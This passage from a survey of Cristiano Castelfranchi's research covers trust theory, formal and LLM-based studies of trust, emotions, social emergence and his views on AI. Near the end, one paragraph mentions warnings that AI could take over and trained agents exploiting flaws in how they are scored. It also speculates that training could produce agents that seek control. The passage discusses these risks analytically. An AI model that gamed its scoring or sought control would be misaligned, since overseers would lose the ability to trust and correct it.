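A bonus that raised Paolo's willingness to 0.9 would raise his product to 0.81. The same bonus would barely help with Luca, because even perfect willingness would bring his product only to 0.5. Luca needs training, which could raise his ability to 0.9 and his product to 0.81. Training would do little for Paolo, since even perfect ability would bring his product only to 0.5. Someone who knew only the figure 0.45 could not choose between the bonus and the training.

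This shows that one overall probability leaves out something Elena needs, but not that probability is the wrong tool. A decision theorist could give her separate estimates of the chance of success with a bonus, with training and with neither, and these would lead her to the same remedies. The formula also multiplies quantities that behave like probabilities. But Elena would still need a reason for the estimates, which she can get only by thinking about what Paolo can do and what he wants. The example therefore supports the claim that trust has parts, but leaves open whether each part is a probability.

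Castelfranchi and Falcone make a similar point about evidence. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going home with a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character, education and morals, not for the probability of an assault. He has no interest in the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. The father can tell which of these facts matter from a theory of the young man's mind, but not from a bare probability.

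Castelfranchi and Falcone also suggest that two situations with the same overall probability could lead to different decisions. A person might rely on a friend she trusts completely for a very hard task, but not on someone she distrusts for an easy one. They report no experiment, but such a difference would be a more serious problem for the economists' view. Different stakes might also explain it, because being cheated can hurt more than being let down by bad luck.

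They also argued against limiting trust to situations where the trusted person would gain by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In strict cooperation, as between the neighbours with the pump and the generator, neither partner would gain by cheating, but each still relies on the other to turn up and do the job properly. It would be odd not to call this trust.

### Later uses in logic and language models

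Castelfranchi and Falcone later formalized the theory in logic with Emiliano Lorini, who was then also at the Rome institute. Their paper *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* formally defines the trusting person's expectations about opportunity, ability and willingness, and distinguishes distrust from a mere lack of trust.

In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) added probability to the theory. They wanted computers to be able to check statements about trust between people and robots, and cited as motivation a fatal crash in which a driver had relied too much on a Tesla's autopilot. They regard Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory as influential and intuitive but lacking a rigorous semantics, an exact account of when its statements are true. Their logic defines competence, disposition and dependence in terms of probabilistic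 beliefs. It can express statements such as "Alice will eventually trust Bob, with probability at least 0.8, to complete the task".

Their running example is a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into $40, then either shares it equally or keeps it all. A purely selfish Bob would keep it all, so game theory predicts that Alice will not invest. But if she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will share, investing is worth $12 on average, more than the $10 she already has. In the logic, Alice's estimate comes from her beliefs about Bob's goals and intentions, and it can change as she watches what he does.

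This realism means that no algorithm can check every statement in the full logic, because an agent's beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, and that history has no fixed length. Huang and colleagues identify restricted versions that a computer can check, some efficiently. Their work also bears on the dispute with the economists, since it keeps the parts of trust separate and measures each by probability.

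Others have turned to large language models, which might assess trust from ordinary conversation without anyone writing out the beliefs by hand. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave four models a summary of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and five invented conversations between a professor and a student who hopes to do a PhD with him. After each conversation, they asked the models what each person wanted, how far each trusted the other in terms of willingness, competence and safety, and how the trust could improve. They scored the models' answers from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a full match) by comparing them with the first author's answers.

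After the opening conversation, all four models got full marks for identifying the goals. GPT-4o did best, losing only one point, on willingness. In the fourth conversation the student admits to missing a second deadline, and the professor questions his ability but gives him an easier task. Three models recognised that trust was now low. Mixtral scored 1 on trust but had the best score on willingness, while GPT-4o scored only 1 on safety. GPT-4o also attributed to the professor a request about research methods that Debnath and colleagues could not find in the conversation. In a second test the models played a supervisor or a student and planned how to win the other's trust. The plans sounded sensible, but nobody measured whether they would make a real person more trusting.

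The results are weak evidence about machines and even weaker evidence about the theory. The models' answers were judged against one person's, and the models were given a summary of the theory, so the study tested whether they could apply it. The summary listed three factors and left out opportunity. Lorini co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent of the Rome group. All four models are now well behind the best available.

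In a follow-up, *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues examined the internal activity of a small open model, GPT-J-6B, without giving it any theory of trust. For each concept, such as competence, they collected 100 one-line stories that illustrated it and 100 that illustrated its opposite. They averaged the model's activity over each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for the concept. They then measured how closely the direction for trust matched the directions for the concepts in five theories, where 1 is a perfect match. Castelfranchi's theory had the highest average, 0.73, followed by the computer scientist Stephen Marsh's at 0.70.

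This ranking depends heavily on which concepts are assigned to each theory. Debnath and colleagues listed risk only under the organisational theory of Mayer and his colleagues, although Castelfranchi and Falcone also make accepting risk essential to any decision to trust. Risk scored −0.85, meaning its direction was nearly opposite to that of trust, so adding it to Castelfranchi and Falcone's list would lower their average to about 0.59, below three of the four rival theories. Dependence, also central to their theory, scored only 0.18.

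### Anticipation and imagination

Trust includes an expectation. To trust Paolo to mend the roof, Elena has to picture it mended before he starts. Castelfranchi's other main line of work in this decade, much of it with Pezzulo, was on how agents form expectations and use them to act.

They pursued it in MindRACES, a European project on moving "from reactive to anticipatory" systems that ran from October 2004 to August 2007. ISTC-CNR led the project, and the institute's listed members included Castelfranchi, Pezzulo, Lorini and Falcone. Falcone, the project's scientific coordinator, puts the total funding at about €2.2 million, including some €650,000 for the Rome institute.

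An ordinary thermostat is reactive, because it starts heating only once the room is cold. An anticipatory one would predict a cold night and start heating beforehand. It would need two representations of the future, one of the temperature it is meant to reach and one of the temperature to expect if it does nothing. Pezzulo, Martin Butz, Castelfranchi and Falcone edited a book on this subject, *The Challenge of Anticipation* (2008), which came out the year after the project ended.

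Expectations also help determine which wishes a person acts on. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri trace the beliefs that turn a desire into an intention, and compare their account with that of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions by their role in plans.

Pezzulo and Castelfranchi took the idea of anticipation furthest in a 2009 paper, *Thinking as the control of imagination*. For example, a man who wants to get a sofa through a narrow door can push it and see what happens, or he can first imagine tilting it, realise that the legs will catch, and imagine turning it round instead. Imagination lets him try out actions without moving the sofa. Pezzulo's *An Active Inference view of cognitive control* (2012) gave a related account of how this ability might have evolved. In this account, early animals needed predictions to control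 their movements, and as their problems became harder, their descendants came to predict more distant consequences without acting. According to Castelfranchi's CV, a 2010 review by the neuroscientists Paul Cisek and John Kalaska cited the 2009 paper as offering one of the most promising hypotheses about how anticipatory control of action evolved.

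## Emotions, social science and views on AI since 2011

In December 2012 College Publications of London published *The Goals of Cognition*, a volume of essays in Castelfranchi's honour. Its editors, Fabio Paglieri, Luca Tummolini, Rino Falcone and Maria Miceli, describe themselves as his pupils and say they put it together without his knowledge. They count thirty-nine essays. ISTC-CNR's page about the book, *FestCris*, gives forty because it includes Castelfranchi's own closing chapter.

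The contributors include the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who model how shame and guilt can sustain cooperation with little need for costly punishment, and a group of computer scientists who analyse trust and distrust in *Othello*. Other chapters deal with depression, self-deception, evolving robots and how politicians display pride in debates. In the *Introduction*, the editors treat the response to their invitations as a measure of Castelfranchi's influence, since at least five people were eager to accept for every one who declined. But people who accept are a friendly sample, so the book is better evidence of how many fields he worked in than of how much he changed them. The editors also write that he grows prouder as his former pupils become more confrontational, and Singh was not the only contributor to use his chapter to disagree.

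In the closing chapter, "Goals, the true center of cognition", Castelfranchi reviews almost forty years of research. He returns to the claim of his 2011 lecture that everything else in cognition revolves around goals, and he counts emotions as part of cognition.

A claim this broad risks becoming empty. Someone who reads about dinosaurs out of curiosity has no use for the knowledge, so the theory can account for her only by treating the knowledge itself as her goal. Emotions are harder for the theory to explain, because people don't usually decide to be afraid to get something.

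### Emotions as beliefs and goals

Castelfranchi had written about emotions since at least *Che figura!* (1988), an Italian book named after what people exclaim when someone makes a bad impression. He did much of his later work on emotions with Miceli, a psychologist. They wrote *Le difese della mente* ("The defences of the mind", 1995) and went on to analyse envy, forgiveness and defensive projection, in which people attribute to others the attitudes they reject in themselves. In each case they asked what a person has to believe and want to be in that state.

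Suppose Giulia has sat an exam and gets the result on Friday. She wants to pass, wants not to fail, and isn't sure which she has done, which is enough for her to both hope she passed and fear she failed. If she remembers on Thursday that she left out a question, failure looks more likely and her fear grows, although she wants to pass just as much as before.

On Friday she learns that she has failed. She is disappointed if she had expected to pass, but only unhappy if she had expected to fail, because disappointment requires an expectation that the news contradicts. If she had expected to fail but passed, she would be relieved. These definitions follow Rainer Reisenzein's chapter for the volume, *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?* (2012). Reisenzein, a psychologist at the University of Greifswald, shares this basic approach with Miceli and Castelfranchi.

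In *Expectancy & Emotion* (2014), Miceli and Castelfranchi analyse emotions that depend on expectations, including anxiety, trust, regret and discouragement. They argue that people judge an outcome against what they expected rather than in absolute terms. An Italian student who expected 28 out of 30 may see a 25 as a loss, while one who expected 20 sees it as a gain.

The book also covers emotions that people foresee and take into account when they decide. In *Anticipation and emotion*, Castelfranchi and Miceli divide expectations of such emotions into "cold" and "hot" ones. Giulia has a cold expectation if she only calculates that she will regret a night out before the exam, and a hot one if she already feels some of that regret while deciding.

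Suppose Giulia has failed an exam and her friend Marta has passed. In *The envious mind* (2007), according to the abstract on PhilPeople, Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that envy combines an unfavourable comparison with ill will. Giulia therefore envies Marta if she believes that Marta is better off and wants Marta to suffer some harm. If Giulia thinks the examiner favoured Marta, she may feel a sense of injustice, which researchers had often considered part of envy but which Miceli and Castelfranchi keep separate. By their definition, a student who wishes she had done as well as Marta, but wishes Marta no harm, is not envious, though many people would say that she was.

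### Is an emotion a compound?

Reisenzein agrees that Giulia's disappointment depends on her beliefs and desires, but he asks what the disappointment itself is. In a 2009 paper, Castelfranchi and Miceli had answered that beliefs, desires and a pleasant or unpleasant feeling fuse into a single experience. They called this experience a gestalt, a whole with properties that none of its parts has, and compared it to a triangle, in which people see each line as a side and no longer as just a line.

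Reisenzein thinks the emotion is only the feeling, and the beliefs and desires cause it. He compares this with sunburn, which means a skin inflammation caused by too much sun, although the sun is not part of the inflammation. People can likewise tell happiness from relief by what caused the feeling, even if the causes are not part of it.

Reisenzein objects that the compound theory gets the object of an emotion wrong. When Giulia is sad that she failed, for example, her belief is about failing but her desire is about passing. If both are parts of her sadness, she ought to be sad about passing as well. Miceli replied to him privately that the object might instead be the frustration of Giulia's desire. Reisenzein answers that someone in Giulia's position is sad first of all about the event, not about what happened to her desire.

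Timing raises another difficulty. Reisenzein holds that a desire disappears once the person learns that it has come true, perhaps within 300 milliseconds. Since a compound cannot outlast its parts, Giulia's joy at passing would end almost before she noticed it, but joy typically lasts for a while.

Castelfranchi's theory of goals suggests an answer. He holds that people both pursue goals and use them to evaluate events. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps that setting after the room reaches 20°C. Similarly, if Giulia still uses her goal of passing to judge the news good, the goal can last as long as her joy. This does not explain why surprise lasts several seconds even though, on Reisenzein's account, the person drops the mistaken belief almost at once.

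Reisenzein also doubts that emotional gestalts exist. Psychologists have studied such fusion almost entirely in perception, and when he examines his own happiness he finds a thought followed by a pleasant feeling. His report conflicts with that of Castelfranchi and Miceli, who also appealed to introspection. Reisenzein suggests a compromise in which the emotion contains the feeling and the new belief, while the desire and the old expectation are only causes of it.

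There is no sign that Castelfranchi accepted the compromise, since in 2014 he still listed hope among mental gestalts. Reisenzein's argument about sadness is hard to answer without a detailed account of how the fusion works, and he thinks Castelfranchi and Miceli had only begun to give one. But the dispute does not affect the analysis of Giulia's exam, because both sides use the same beliefs and desires to distinguish hope, fear and disappointment.

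### Why minds are not enough

Castelfranchi also applies the idea of wholes with new properties to society. In *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014), he argues that researchers have to explain human behaviour at several levels: the mind, the brain, biological evolution, the patterns that many people produce together, cultural history and individual development. He wants them to identify mechanisms, because laws and correlations can predict what will happen without explaining why.

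Castelfranchi has criticised neuroscientific explanations of trust and altruism. Experimenters found that the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting in a game that economists use to measure trust. Castelfranchi finds the result interesting but denies that it explains trust as he and Falcone analysed it. He similarly argues that even if a brain scan showed that a donor expected to feel good after giving, this would not establish that she gave for that reason.

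Castelfranchi does want explanations to connect the levels, and he expects the concepts of belief and goal to remain in use once they are explained at a lower level, as valence did. Chemists explained valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, by the electric charges of its particles, and kept using the term. They abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, because they found nothing at a lower level that corresponded to it.

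The same reasoning applies to minds and societies. A town might have two equally good schools. If a few better-off families happen to choose North School, its exam results rise because of the pupils it now has. Other parents who can afford to move see the results and choose it too, and after ten years the town's rich and poor children hardly meet. Explaining this requires knowing what the parents believed and wanted, since they moved because they cared about results. But that isn't enough, because no parent intended to divide the town and perhaps none noticed.

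Castelfranchi uses "emergence" for the rise of such a pattern from many separate actions, and "immergence" for the process by which the pattern then acts back on people's minds. In the town, the division gives parents a new belief, that North is the better school, and a new goal, to get a place there. When they act on the goal, they deepen the division, which strengthens the belief. Some parents may come to understand this loop and deliberately support or resist it, but it can continue without their understanding.

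Castelfranchi considers this loop the mechanism missing from Adam Smith's image of an invisible hand that leads individuals to promote ends they never intended. In his account, an unplanned pattern lasts if it helps reproduce the behaviour that produces it. He rejects the view, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that an unplanned order is the best possible, and asserts that such orders systematically favour the powerful.

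He also disagrees with the idea, which he attributes to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, that people play social roles only through habit. For example, a parent may choose a school deliberately, after months of comparing several, and still help to divide the town. Castelfranchi's own example is consumers, who he thinks could not play their role well if they realised how marketing creates their needs.

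He concludes that only computer simulations with populations of artificial agents can simultaneously model minds, social patterns and how each influences the other. He offers no such simulation in the article. Others were less confident. According to the *Introduction*, Mario Paolucci's chapter in the 2012 volume presents social simulation as one of the best chances of understanding society, but also discusses why it had largely failed to produce substantial results.

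### Science, business and AI

Castelfranchi ended the 2014 article by worrying that big data would let researchers predict behaviour without understanding it. He had made a related complaint about science policy in December 2007, in *Six critical remarks on science and the construction of the knowledge society*, arguing that "knowledge society" mainly means an economy in which companies treat knowledge as capital, and that research has become subordinate to production.

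He wrote that people also want knowledge for its own sake, and that regular external rewards weaken that motive. Even students who were excited by a subject always asked him what it was for. He wanted public investment in curiosity-driven research, but advised against defending it as a source of profitable inventions, because he thought politicians and businessmen don't look that far ahead. The piece is a short polemic, and he cites no studies to support the claim about motives.

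He later applied the argument to AI. In 2020 he published "For a Science-oriented, Socially Responsible, and Self-aware AI", and the University of Bologna's *For a science oriented AI not servant of the business* (2021) announces a lecture by him on 22 February 2021. Two sets of student notes cover the lecture's themes, so the wording may not always be his. One, headed *For a Science-oriented AI & not servant of the business*, is undated but probably comes from the same occasion. The other, in La Forgia and Orlandi's *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is shorter.

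According to both sets of notes, Castelfranchi thinks AI researchers should aim first at understanding, with economic results as a side effect. By trying to build something that cooperates, for example, they can learn what cooperation is. He rejects the complaint that they anthropomorphise machines, arguing that they do the opposite by turning words such as "intelligence" into general concepts that no longer apply only to people.

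Castelfranchi distrusts talk of "beneficial" AI because it does not specify who benefits. Software that sets warehouse shifts may raise the owner's profits while ruining the workers' evenings, so he argues that AI has to choose a side first. That goes too far as a general rule, because people sometimes share an interest, as in his own account of strict cooperation. It is still fair to ask who benefits from any particular system.

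The question also matters for systems that make choices on a user's behalf. Parents and teachers sometimes serve a child's interests against the child's wishes, which Castelfranchi calls a "tutelary" role. An artificial assistant might play the same role, but a shop's recommendation system could look equally helpful while serving the seller. Castelfranchi acknowledges that it is unclear who should judge what is good for the user. He would like a "life navigator" that makes him think about why he wants to buy something and who is trying to persuade him, instead of telling him what to buy. This partly avoids the problem because it leaves the choice to him.

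Castelfranchi holds that users need a system's reasons to know whose interests it serves. He means reasons in the everyday sense, not a display of the algorithm. If a program rejects a woman's loan application, she will probably learn little from its code, but she can use the answer that her income is too irregular. He argues that a system needs a model of reasons and motives to give such answers, which is partly why he treats AI as a science. The stated reason would also have to be the one that produced the decision, which a plausible answer does not guarantee.

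Castelfranchi also wants "disagreement technologies" that bring conflicts into the open. He thinks many conflicts between social groups need a political solution because no technical one exists. For example, if a city can afford either a tram line or a hospital wing, better data may show what each would cost but cannot settle who should go without. Technology could give a voice to people who cannot protest, and reveal the interests behind a proposal. He also thinks algorithms that judge which online claims are true are necessary, but asks how people will be able to tell a conflict over values from one over facts.

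According to both sets of notes, he dismissed as science fiction the idea that robots and agents will govern in their own interest. He was concerned about the companies and governments whose interests they may serve. But in *Artificial liars* (2000), according to the abstract on PhilPeople, he predicted that computers would deliberately deceive people, sometimes for fraud or war and sometimes for the user's own good.

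The dismissal still looks too quick. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take over. Researchers have also seen trained agents exploit flaws in the way they are scored. Such cases show that agents can pursue something other than what their makers wanted, but not that they have interests of their own or want to govern. Castelfranchi's own theory, however, suggests that agents may not need such interests to be dangerous. Evolution gave people hunger long before anyone knew about proteins or vitamins, and training might similarly produce agents that seek control although nobody intended it. Those agents might serve nobody's interests, so asking whose interests they serve would miss the danger.

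### Latest work

Castelfranchi's latest confirmed publication is *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, accepted by a journal in September 2022, when he was 78. In it he criticises the theory that the mind has two separate systems, one automatic and one deliberative, and argues that the two interact closely. He gave his affiliation as the National Research Council (CNR) in Rome. The CNR's repository lists him at ISTC, but neither record shows whether he still holds a post there.
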